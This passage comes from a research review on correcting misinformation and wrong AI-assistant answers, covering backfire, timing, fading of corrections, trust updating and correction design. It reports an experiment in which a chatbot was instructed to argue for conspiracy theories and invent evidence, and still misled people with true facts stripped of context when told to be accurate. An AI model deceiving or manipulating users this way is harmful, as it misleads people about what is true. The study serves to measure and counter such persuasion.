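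Chan and Albarracín obtained this figure by giving persistence effects a negative sign and averaging them with correction effects. In the example with ratings of 20, 80 and 50, this method would average +30 and –30 to get zero, even though the correction had removed half of the claim's influence. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared the method to judging a diet by averaging the five pounds someone lost with the five they had hoped to lose but didn't. His reanalysis found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of –0.39, but he warned against quoting even these separate averages as facts about corrections, because they combined very different studies.

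Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* that October. They attributed the null result to inappropriate pooling and estimated that 35% of the papers they reviewed had cited it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that their zero point meant equal correction and persistence, and that they had never said corrections had no effect. They gave the correction effect alone as 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). Only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, so combining the two effects let the researchers use all the data for their main aim, which was to study what makes corrections more or less successful. They also disputed Butler and colleagues'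 count of 18 misleading citations among the 52 papers, finding only six.

Chan and Albarracin's other defence is weaker. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing from the published correction effects, as did studies in which little misinformation persisted from the published persistence effects. Combining the two gave more balanced results, which they took as a sign that the combined measure was more valid. But combining effects with opposite biases can balance the results without removing either bias. If researchers tend not to publish failed corrections, the estimate of 0.39 is probably too high, and the persistence estimate may be too.

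Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both sides accept that corrections reduce false beliefs about science and that those beliefs keep some influence. Butler and colleagues have the better case about the average, because most readers would take "not successful" to mean the corrections achieved nothing.

A developer testing corrections to AI answers could avoid this problem by including three groups of users: one that sees the right answer from the start, one that sees only the wrong answer, and one that sees the wrong answer and then the correction. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much of the wrong answer's influence remained, and comparing it with the second would show how much the correction had removed. The developer would also need to ask users about more than accuracy. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects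 of misinformation*, argue that research has focused too much on whether people think a claim is accurate and too little on what they infer, intend and do.

### Corrections rarely backfire

A correction backfires if it leaves people believing the false claim more strongly than they would have without it. Researchers have mainly suggested that this could happen because people defend a belief that matters to their worldview, or because a correction that repeats a claim makes it more familiar and therefore easier to believe. Prike and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the first effect is rare and that there is little evidence for the second.

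They then tested an especially risky case, correcting a claim people have never heard. In one story, a football club's star player misses an important match, and some participants read only that a failed drug test was *not* the reason. This correction could mislead readers according to both the retrieval account, because it makes the drug test familiar, and the gap account, because it offers a cause for an otherwise unexplained absence.

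Prike and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,156 participants in total. In the first two, such corrections did not increase reliance on the false claim, either immediately or a week later. The third used stories chosen to make people sceptical of the correction, and it found mixed evidence of backfire. An earlier study had found that a correction backfired in one story, but the effect was not significant in its second experiment, which used a wider range of materials.

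This matters for AI assistants because users often skim. Someone may skip the sentence with the wrong dose and first see that dose in a notice that quotes and rejects it. The experiments suggest that repeating the error is low-risk if the user trusts the notice, and Kan and colleagues' results suggest that it can help. This conclusion doesn't extend to a checker with a record of false alarms, whose users have reason to doubt its reports.

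### AI answers come with their reasons attached

AI assistants usually add reasons, examples and advice to their claims in fluent prose, so a wrong answer often reaches the user as part of a connected explanation. This plausibly makes the answer harder to correct. The warehouse experiments found that claims gain influence by explaining other facts, and Chan and colleagues found more persistence when people had thought of reasons for a false claim. But this conclusion is an inference from misinformation research, not a result about AI answers.

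One step in this inference is weak, because Chan and colleagues' finding concerns reasons that people generated themselves, while an assistant supplies the reasons for its answer. People may be less attached to reasons they have only read. But users often plan around an answer or ask follow-up questions about it, and may add their own reasons as they do.

The effect should also depend on the kind of error. A wrong dose is relatively easy to replace, because the notice can give the correct one, 100 mg instead of 500 mg. Suppose instead that the man asks why his mother gets dizzy when she stands up. The assistant blames an inner-ear infection and explains how it would disturb her balance. A later notice says only that no source supports this answer. The man now has no explanation for her dizziness, much like the students who learned that the closet was empty. If the notice added that labetalol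 can lower blood pressure on standing, he would have another cause to consider.

A checker that only compares an answer with a reference text may be unable to supply an alternative explanation. It can report that the text does not support a diagnosis of ear infection without identifying what is causing the dizziness. Its notices would then resemble the plain correction in the 1993 experiment, which left the number of false inferences almost unchanged.

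Users' trust in the assistant and repetition within an answer could also make errors harder to correct. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source or when people had seen it several times. A long AI answer may repeat a wrong figure in its opening sentence, a table and a closing summary, and a user who trusts the assistant will take it as reliable each time. It is unknown whether repetition within one answer has the same effect as repetition across separate messages.

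Even a correction that completely replaces the wrong claim may leave in place the conclusions the user drew from it. If the man had decided from the 500 mg figure that his mother's doctor was undertreating her, and a notice then gave only the right dose, he would have to work out for himself that his suspicion no longer had any basis. The notice could address the suspicion directly by stating that 100 mg twice daily is a normal starting dose and that a prescription for that amount is no sign of undertreatment.

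## How timing affects a correction, and how long its effect lasts

A faster checker reaches more users before they act, but an early correction isn't necessarily more convincing or easier to remember. The evidence comes from misinformation research, mostly studies using news headlines and invented stories.

### Tags that follow a judgement

Brashier and colleagues asked 2,683 people to rate the accuracy of 36 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 4. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag beside each headline. Another group rated the headline first and then saw the tag on a separate screen. A third group saw the tag first, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

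People who saw the tag after the headline misclassified 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group, while those who saw it with the headline misclassified only 8.6% fewer. Showing the tag before the headline gave no reliable benefit. People who saw it then misclassified 6.6% more headlines than the control group in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other.

Brashier and colleagues think the late tag works as feedback. A person who has just rated a headline has made a judgement that the tag can confirm or contradict. People remember feedback better when it surprises them, either by correcting a confident mistake or by confirming an unsure guess. When the tag appears beside the headline, people can copy it without making a judgement of their own. If this is right, late corrections of AI answers might also be memorable, because people tend to feel sure of answers they have looked up.

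Two other studies also found that a correction works better after a claim than before it. *The Effects of Message Order and Debiasing Information in Misinformation Correction* (Dai, Yu and Shen, 2021) used a report of a traffic accident that gave a wrong cause and a right one. The correction worked best when it came second and explained how the mistake arose, and the benefit lasted at least a week. Connor Desai and Reimers found no benefit from such explanations, but they counted references to the false claim, whereas Dai and colleagues measured recall and attitudes.

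Nadarevic and Fazio, in *The timing of fact-checking feedback and its consequences for underlying memory processes*, showed people statements about products and gave a verdict before or after each one. People remembered both the statement and the verdict better when the verdict came second. Nadarevic and Fazio suggest two explanations that don't depend on feedback. People who already know the verdict may read the statement less carefully, and they may fail to connect it with the verdict in memory.

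Neither study tested a correction shown alongside the claim. Showing them together is an AI developer's main alternative to a late correction, because a checker can't correct an answer before the assistant writes it.

The gap between 25.3% and 8.6% is a poor guide to that choice because it combines true and false headlines. After a week, late tags had lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.12 points on the four-point scale, compared with 0.08 for tags shown alongside the headlines. That difference could be due to chance. Most of the advantage of late tags came from true headlines, which people believed more if they saw a "true" tag after giving their own rating. An assistant that sends notices only about wrong answers might therefore gain little from waiting, while one that also confirms right answers could gain more.

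Confirmations might also limit how much corrections make people doubt true statements. *Timing Matters* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,066 people judged statements about the war in Ukraine. *What Really Works Against Disinformation?*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, reports that people who read corrections afterwards trusted false statements less but also became somewhat more wary of true ones.

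The late tags in Brashier and colleagues' experiments were also hard to miss, because each had a screen to itself. Suppose every user sees a correction inside an answer, but only some open a side panel containing one. If the two estimates for false headlines are taken at face value, about two thirds of users (0.081 divided by 0.123) would have to open the panel for it to do as much good as the correction inside the answer. Using the figures for all headlines, a third would be enough.

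### Waiting minutes, days or a week

Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer wait might help even more, because delayed feedback can work better than immediate feedback when people learn from multiple-choice tests. Walter and Tukachinsky found the opposite in their pooled analysis, where corrections were weaker after a time lag. But the studies with a lag may also differ in other ways, such as their topics or the wording of their corrections. Experiments that vary only the lag are better evidence, but there are few.

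In the last of three experiments in *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news*, Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested whether delaying a correction by several minutes changed its effect. They asked 206 students to rate some headlines before a quiz that took at least seven minutes, and others after it. The students then saw each headline with its key detail missing, tried to recall the detail, and read a true version. They remembered 62% of the false details from headlines shown after the quiz and 59% from those shown before it. In the final test, the longer delay made no detectable difference to how often they recalled the true detail or gave the false one instead.

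In *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Jia (2024) tested longer lags with 86 undergraduates. The students read the start of several short stories, such as one about a fire at a textile factory. They read the rest, which included a correction, immediately, a day later or a week later.

| Experiment | When the correction came | When the effect was measured | Effect of a later correction |
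|---|---|---|---|
| Brashier and colleagues | With the headline or seconds after it | One week later | Better at telling true from false, but no clear difference for false headlines alone |
| Kemp and colleagues | Before or after an added wait of at least seven minutes | Same session | No detectable difference |
| Rich and Zaragoza | Minutes or two days after the error | Several times, up to two days after the correction | No detectable difference |
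| Jia | Immediately, one day or one week after the error | Right after the correction | Worse after a week on some measures |

Jia's one-week result is the only evidence in these experiments that later corrections work less well, and it is weak. In the first of two studies, where the correction gave an alternative explanation, students who read it after a week drew more false inferences than those who read it immediately or after a day. In the second, the same students read corrections from an authoritative source, and a week's delay was worse than a day's but not detectably worse than no delay. When Jia asked directly about belief, the delay mattered only in the first study, and only for stories less relevant to students' lives.

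The three groups had just 25 to 31 students each. Jia also had no group that read the stories without a correction, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the correction and how much from students forgetting the stories over a week.

Miller, Wissman and Peterson (2021) found no overall difference between delays of ten minutes and two days. In their published plan for the study, the delay falls between the correction and the test, so it is a retention interval, and the result isn't evidence about when to send a correction. Jia nonetheless cites the study, in *The continued influence effect*, as further evidence that the timing of a correction doesn't matter.

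Considering delays of seconds separately from delays of days resolves much of the apparent conflict. Brashier and colleagues compared a tag that people saw while judging a headline with one they saw just after, so a few seconds could change the tag's effect. In the other experiments, everyone had already taken in the claim, and only the wait varied. Extending the wait by a few minutes or to two days made no detectable difference, while a week may have made the correction somewhat less effective. This doesn't explain Walter and Tukachinsky's result. The experiments could have missed a small effect of waiting, or the pooled studies with longer lags may have had weaker corrections for some other reason.

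None of these experiments compared a correction after a few seconds with one after an hour. They also didn't test delays between about half an hour and a day, when users would probably read many of the corrections sent to an inbox. Participants also had little reason to think about the claim while they waited. But a user might spend those hours asking follow-up questions about a wrong answer or repeating it to other people, which could make a late correction less effective than the experiments suggest.

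A late correction has the one advantage of being fresher in the user's memory when they next need it. If the man with the pill box gets a wrong answer on Monday and next needs the dose on Sunday, he has six days to forget a correction that came on Monday, but only one to forget a correction that came on Saturday. How much this matters depends on how quickly a correction's effect fades.

### How quickly the effect fades

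Much of a correction's effect can disappear within a week. In Prike and colleagues' second experiment, whether people had read a correction accounted for 49% of the variation in their reliance on a false claim, with other factors set aside. Among people tested a week later, it accounted for 7%. The influence of the false claim also shrank, from 43% to 15%, so people had probably forgotten some of both the claim and the correction.

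The effects of political fact-checks seem to fade at a similar pace. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song first tested claims about American politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley. They measured belief right after the fact-check and again two weeks later, when the effect had largely gone. Their second experiment used misleading claims that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris supported defunding the police. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect of a fact-check weakened after about five to seven days.

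Some participants in the second experiment received reminders to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate. The reminders didn't repeat the whole fact-check, but people who received them were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks. An assistant could send a similar reminder when a user returns to a corrected topic, although too many reminders would add to the notifications that users already ignore.

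Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, followed people for a month. Their 612 participants rated 16 false and 16 true claims from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Of these, 410 then read a short explanation of why each claim was false or true. The researchers calculated how much of each person's change in belief had disappeared after a month:

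b = (d − i) / (p − i)

where p is the person's belief before the correction, i is their belief immediately after it, and d is their belief a month later. If someone's rating falls from 8 to 2 and then climbs back to 5, b is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2), or 0.5, so half of the change has gone. For eight false claims chosen to make the comparison with true ones fairer, the average was 0.49. Across all 16 false claims, people believed 12% immediately after the corrections and 27% a month later.

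So about half of the change lasted a month, whereas the political fact-checks had lost most of their effect in two weeks. The way the corrections were written and presented may explain part of the difference. Swire-Thompson and colleagues wrote about 57 words for each one, cited a reputable source, showed people their earlier rating and asked how surprised they were. Belief in the political claims may also have returned faster because people kept hearing them during an election campaign. The man is unlikely to keep hearing that labetalol starts at 500 mg, but he may see the figure again if he scrolls up to the old answer.

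Presenting a correction as a story doesn't seem to make it last longer. In three experiments with 2,279 people, *You don't have to tell a story!* compared corrections built around characters and events with plain factual ones. The stories were no more effective, even after two days, when a story might have helped by being easier to remember.

The effect of a correction may fade faster in older people. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, who attribute this finding to *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information* by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, found no link with age in their own study. However, only four of their participants were over 65, so the study was unlikely to detect one.

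### Remembering that the claim was false

On the retrieval account of continued influence, people can recall a claim without remembering that it was false. Dai and colleagues say this is most likely when the rejected claim has no clear opposite to replace it. "An ear infection" has no clear opposite, so after a few weeks the man might remember only that his question about dizziness had something to do with an ear infection.

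To test whether forgetting explains why beliefs return, Swire-Thompson and colleagues also asked participants whether the study had presented each claim as true or false. They called it dissenting when someone remembered that the study had presented a claim as false but believed it anyway. People dissented on 7.0% of false claims right after the correction and 6.2% a month later, so they did not become less willing to accept the corrections. Over the same month, the share of false claims that people believed and thought the study had presented as true rose from 4.1% to 15.6%.

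People who remembered the corrections less well also went back further toward their original beliefs. Swire-Thompson and colleagues estimate that memory explained 66% of the differences between people after adjusting for measurement error, or about 34% without that adjustment (a correlation of 0.58). Even the lower figure may overstate the effect of forgetting, because someone who has come to believe a claim again, for whatever reason, may guess that the study said it was true. The researchers found that it made no difference whether they asked about memory or belief first, but people could make the same guess in either order.

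Forgetting also doesn't easily explain Rich and Zaragoza's results, in which belief in the error rose over two days while people still remembered the correction. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary of Chae, Groeling and Song's work, suggests that people may still know the truth but no longer have it "top of mind" when they need it.

How well people remember a correction may matter more than whether they remember it at all. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated headlines, read corrections, and rated the headlines again immediately and after either a week or a month. They also reported how sure they were that they had seen each headline corrected. Their beliefs stayed more accurate when they confidently recognized the correction. When they were less sure,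 their beliefs improved less and were sometimes less accurate than before. Participants recognized corrections most confidently when they had been shown both the false headline and the true one.

These links between confidence and belief don't prove that confident recognition keeps beliefs accurate. Some headlines may be easier both to remember and to believe or reject, and some people may have read more carefully. The evidence on the correction's format is firmer because the researchers controlled the format. For labetalol, that evidence supports giving both the wrong figure, 500 mg, and the right one, 100 mg, rather than the right one alone.

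How much of an error a correction should repeat may depend on how familiar the error is. In Kemp and colleagues' first experiment, students saw each false headline twice and later recalled the true detail better if the correction had repeated the false headline in full. In the second, students saw the headlines once, took the quiz before the corrections, and did better when they first had to recall the missing detail themselves. Either the single viewing or the wait before the corrections could have caused the reversal, but the third experiment found no effect of the wait, so the number of viewings is the likelier cause.

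### When users have already acted

Participants in all these experiments read the correction, so the experiments don't test the first two of the five steps, which are whether a correction arrives in time and whether people see it. Participants who see a late tag on a headline have only rated the headline, but many users of an assistant may have already acted on its answer by the time a correction arrives.

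Among users who read the correction, those who have already acted on the wrong figure may respond differently from those who haven't. Having relied on it could make the correction more surprising and so easier to remember, which would fit the feedback account. It could also give them a reason to doubt the correction, because accepting it would mean admitting a mistake that might have hurt someone. Participants who rate headlines have almost no such mistake to admit, so the experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Brashier and colleagues' result may also not apply to casual users. They point out that people who scroll without assessing what they read may form weaker first impressions, which would give a late tag less to correct.

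Actions also have effects that last longer than a memory. If the man copies "500 mg twice daily" onto a card taped to the pill box, the card will still show the wrong dose after he has forgotten the notice. If he corrects the card as soon as he reads the notice, he can forget the notice by the evening without putting his mother at risk.

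## What experiments on corrected AI answers have found

The few experiments that have corrected an AI system's answers resemble the case of the man with the pill box more closely than the experiments with headlines and warehouse fires do. But their participants were paid volunteers and students, none of whom could harm anyone by acting on a wrong answer.

### Rebutting a chatbot's false claims

Corrections worked most clearly in research that first misled people on purpose. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual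 safeguards. In that experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points.

People in that group then received a two-part correction. First they read a notice that the chatbot might have used false information, and confirmed they understood it. Then they chatted with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. In the second experiment, with ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to about three points below where it had started. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99% after the chatbot presented invented evidence, and ended at 10% after the correction.

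Comparing people's final belief in the theory with their starting point understates the continued influence of the false claims, because the rebuttal gave people new arguments against the theory as well as removing false arguments for it. A better comparison is with people whose chatbot argued against the theory from the outset. They ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. By this comparison, the false claims were still having an effect of between six and ten points after the correction. This estimate is rough, because a chatbot told to persuade may argue harder than one told to correct.

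The researchers had an ethical duty to correct everyone they had misled, so there was no uncorrected group for comparison. Some of the fall in belief might have happened anyway after the first conversation ended. People who had just confirmed that a chatbot had probably lied to them may also have felt obliged to lower their ratings. The experiments can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the rebuttal, and nobody measured belief again after a delay.

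The second chatbot also had an advantage over an ordinary checker because it could read the instructions that told the first one to mislead. Most of the first chatbot's claims were not clearly false. In the first experiment, about 27% of the checkable claims it made for a theory were clearly false. In the third, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate claims, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by presenting true facts without their context. A checker that compares each sentence with a source would find little to correct in such an answer.

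Two other results are more encouraging for developers. In the fourth experiment, three of the newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and corrections from the older GPT-4o still reversed the effect. A correcting model may therefore not need to be as capable as the one it corrects, at least when it has the full transcript. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, so the users most misled by a wrong answer may also be the easiest to correct.

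### Revealing whether an answer was right

Warren and colleagues used a much simpler correction. After participants saw the chatbot's answer, the next screen gave the correct answer and stated whether the chatbot had been right. Most participants saw the chatbot's answer with a clue to its reliability, such as a label of high or low confidence, a percentage or a set of source icons. Before the correction, these clues made little difference, with people rating answers at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy when the clue showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. After the correction, the type of clue had no detectable effect on trust, but whether the chatbot had been right had a very large effect (d = 1.94).

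Among participants who had seen a confidence clue, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale after good news and fell by 1.42 after bad news, so the correction accounted for about three quarters of the gap between the two. Confident errors damaged trust the most, but the confidence clue changed the result by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is a smaller effect than the study's interviews would suggest, where one person said of a confident wrong answer, "I'll be very mad."

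Participants gave these trust ratings after a single question, so they knew nothing else about the chatbot's record. A regular user can weigh one error against many earlier answers, which may be why 49% of the people surveyed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reported that false answers had not changed their trust.

### Second opinions

A second opinion may reveal that something is wrong without making clear which source to believe. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second opinions in three experiments that predate most other work on corrected AI answers. In the first, 428 online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model gave its verdict on every review and was correct on 15. Some participants also saw another worker's judgement.

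Second opinions reduced over-reliance (following an AI when it is wrong) but increased under-reliance (rejecting an AI when it is right). When the other worker usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over 20 reviews the second opinion prevented about 0.6 mistakes and caused about 0.9. Accuracy did not change significantly.

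With those two percentages, second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time (12.0 divided by 18.1). If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 95% of the time, second opinions would prevent 0.6 mistakes per 100 answers and cause 5.8.

Much of the harm came from the poor quality of the second opinions. The workers who agreed with the AI most often still disagreed with it on an average of 4.7 reviews out of 20, and they were right about only 2.0 of those, or 43%. The workers who disagreed most often were right in only 26% of their disagreements, barely above the AI's 25% error rate across all reviews. Participants reacted about as strongly to disagreement from either group, perhaps because they never learned who had been right. A more accurate checker might cause much less under-reliance.

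The median participant also finished the whole experiment in under three minutes, although reading all 20 reviews, each 280 to 300 words long, would take more than 20 minutes at an ordinary pace. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used agreement between the two sources as a shortcut for judging the AI, without working out which was right about a particular review. Someone skimming an answer on a phone might do the same, but a person worried about a parent's medicine would probably take more care.

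The third experiment had 336 participants. Those outside the control group saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button, and between 34% and 39% of them did so at least once. Across everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and the fall in over-reliance was no longer statistically significant.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers matched 31 people who had asked for second opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI with similar people who did not have the option to ask. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong verdicts 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. But the group was small and had chosen to ask, and matching people on age, education and similar traits can't ensure that they were equally inclined to doubt the AI. Under-reliance did rise among the 44 people who asked for opinions from workers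 who usually disagreed with the AI.

### How feedback changes later reliance

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether feedback after one decision changes how much people rely on the assistant's next answer. Working alone, students answered reasoning questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that tried to persuade them of a particular answer. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some students saw the correct answer after each discussion (ground-truth feedback). On the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student.

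The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, this was a question they had felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, it was a question they had answered correctly and very confidently, so anyone who adopted the assistant's answer gave up a correct one.

| Fifth question | Assistant's record on the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
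|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Student unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student sure and right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student sure and right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how often students followed it. In the second experiment, students who received no feedback rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often.

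Feedback helped students resist a bad assistant, but it helped less when they knew little about the subject. After the assistant had answered four out of four questions wrong, 61% of students still adopted its answer to a question they were unsure about. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, so the "unsure" rows probably better reflect everyday use.

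In the fourth row of the table, 67% of students who received feedback gave up a right answer when an assistant with a perfect record until then contradicted it, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback on the same record. Confirming right answers can help people believe true claims, as the research on headlines found, but it may also make them more likely to accept a reliable assistant's mistake.

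The feedback in these experiments was immediate, always correct, and available for every question, whereas a checker's notices are often late, sometimes mistaken, and usually limited to the answers it flags. The assistants were also unrealistic, because no commercial assistant is wrong four times out of four. When the assistant had been wrong on two of four questions, 80% of unsure students still followed it. A user who learns of one error among dozens of good answers has much less reason than those students to stop following the assistant.

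### Why opinions of an assistant change slowly

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a benchmark for how much one error should matter. Suppose the man thinks his assistant gets 80% of drug questions right, and holds this view as firmly as if he had checked ten answers and found eight correct. When he learns that another answer was wrong, his estimate should fall to 8 out of 11, or 73%. In general, his estimate should change by

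(f − m) / (n + 1)

where f is 1 if the new answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is his current estimate, and n is the number of checked answers that his experience is worth. Here, (0 − 0.80) / 11 is about −0.07.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people changed their estimates of an AI assistant's accuracy, on average, by only 0.52 times the amount that Bayes' rule implies. The 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that correctly answered 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. After each of ten questions per task, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

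The next table applies that figure to the man's estimate, assuming that every new answer he learns about was wrong.

| Errors he has learned about | Estimate by Bayes' rule | Estimate at 0.52 of the Bayesian change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 76% |
| 2 | 67% | 73% |
| 3 | 62% | 70% |
| 4 | 57% | 68% |

If he stops asking the assistant about doses once his estimate falls below 70%, he would stop after two corrections under Bayes' rule and after four at the slower rate. With one correction a month, he would rely on the assistant for two months longer.

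The true shortfall may be smaller than half. Biswas and colleagues estimated n for each person by asking participants to predict how far one right or wrong answer would change their opinion. People who exaggerated in these predictions would seem slow to update, and random errors in the predictions would have the same effect. Slow updating can also be sensible when corrections are unreliable. The feedback in this experiment was always right, but a user whose checker often raises false alarms has good reason to update more slowly.

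Participants' opinions of the assistant's accuracy also carried over between tasks. Those who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next with an estimate about three points higher, even though the assistant's accuracy was completely different. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational choice, which seems too strict, since a mistake in one subject can be some evidence about a model's reliability in another. But carry-over could be a problem for the man, because a long run of good recipes might keep up his trust in the assistant's answers about medicines. Participants who thought the assistant more accurate also handed more questions over to it.

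People can be slow to change their opinion of an assistant and still accept a correction to a particular answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 people estimated from photographs of faces the chance that each person was over 21. An AI system then announced whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The study collected 60,252 pairs of estimates, with one estimate in each pair made before the announcement and one after.

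Participants with confident estimates barely changed them when the AI agreed, but changed them substantially when it disagreed. After the AI disagreed, those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%, and those who had put it at 90% or more lowered theirs by 20 points. Participants near the middle, whose estimates leaned only slightly against the AI's answer, changed them by eight points.

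Bayes' rule would produce nearly the opposite pattern. The AI answered "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not. That answer should raise a participant's estimate that the person was over 21 from 2.5% to about 7%, or from 45% to about 69%. Participants therefore changed their estimates too much when they had been sure and too little when they had been unsure. Some of the apparent overreaction may have come from careless first estimates, which participants made in a median of four seconds and could correct once the AI disagreed. The calculation also assumes that the AI and the participant made independent errors, although both judged the same photograph.

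These large shifts suggest that a confident user can accept a contradiction, much as people remember feedback better when it surprises them. Even so, the average participant, at 31.8%, still thought the person was probably under 21. The AI was right 76% of the time, while participants were right only 66% of the time even after revising, so most would have done better to follow it. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, but this made little difference to how much they revised their estimates.

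### Who issues the correction

There is little evidence that people accept a correction more readily from one kind of source than another. In Sen and Lee's experiment, the source of the correction made no significant difference to belief. However, Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled analysis of misinformation research found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error. Sen and Lee's groups may have been too small to detect this benefit.

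Lu and colleagues' second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the stated source of a second opinion affects reliance on AI. Everyone outside a control group saw second opinions labeled as coming from either a crowd worker or a second AI model. The opinions came from the same pool under both labels, and the label had no significant effect on over-reliance or under-reliance. People seem to have reacted to the disagreement and paid little attention to who disagreed.

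In the fourth experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed questions with GPT-5 or with another participant, without knowing which. The AI persuaded them 83% of the time, and human advisers persuaded them 65% of the time. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and nearly everyone who talked to it guessed that it was an AI. About half of those with a human adviser also guessed that they were talking to an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as those who guessed correctly. This suggests that the AI was more persuasive because of what it wrote, not because participants thought it was an AI. A good record raised the AI's success rate on the final question from 55% to 90% but made no significant difference for human advisers.

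How much a correction explains may therefore matter more than who sends it. In the third experiment, some students received a single line from the AI naming an answer instead of a conversation. Among students without feedback who had confidently given a wrong answer, a conversation with an AI that argued for the right answer persuaded 81%, while the single line persuaded 25%. Conversations were less persuasive when the AI argued for a wrong answer, at 48%, while the single line persuaded 32%. The comparison was exploratory, and the right and wrong AI answers went to different students. It also covered the students' own errors, not errors they had taken from an AI.

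Warren and colleagues' verdict was nearly as short as that single line, yet it changed trust greatly, probably because it came from the researchers, whom participants had no reason to doubt. A notice in a side panel is more like the AI's single line. The man has no independent proof that the checker is right about 100 mg, so he may treat the notice as one more opinion unless it includes evidence, such as a passage from the drug's leaflet.

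### Which steps the experiments tested

Nearly all of these experiments delivered the correction within minutes and put it where participants could hardly miss it. They therefore measure the effect of a correction that people see, which is an upper limit on its effect in ordinary use. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, for example, belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2. If only half the participants had seen the correction, average belief would have ended four points above its starting level instead of about six below. At least 71% would have had to see it for the average to return to its starting level.

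In the table, "revised" includes changes in how much people later relied on the assistant. Costello and colleagues tested revision only in part, by rebutting individual claims and then measuring belief in the theory those claims supported.

| Experiment | In time | Seen | Accepted | Revised | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | No decision to make | Guaranteed | Tested | Partly tested | Not tested |
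| Warren and colleagues | No decision to make | Guaranteed | Not tested, only trust | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues, always shown | Guaranteed | On screen every time | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues, on request | Guaranteed | Tested: 34% to 39% asked at least once | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, with feedback | Always after the decision | Guaranteed | Not tested | Tested on a later question | For minutes only |
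| Biswas and colleagues | Always after the decision | Guaranteed | Not tested | Tested on later questions | For minutes only |
| Kovach and colleagues | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |

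## Ways to deliver a correction so that it is used

Developers can rarely make users read a correction, but they can choose when and where it appears, what it contains and whether the user can continue without responding. The table lists six such choices. None of the tests in the table involved a late correction of an AI answer, so the support for each choice is partly inference.

| Design choice | Step it mainly helps | Closest test | Main cost |
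|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer until the check is done | In time | Chatbot users, but only for waiting and streaming | Everyone waits |
| Edit the answer in place and mark the change | Seen | Hospital order forms | A mistaken checker can spoil right answers |
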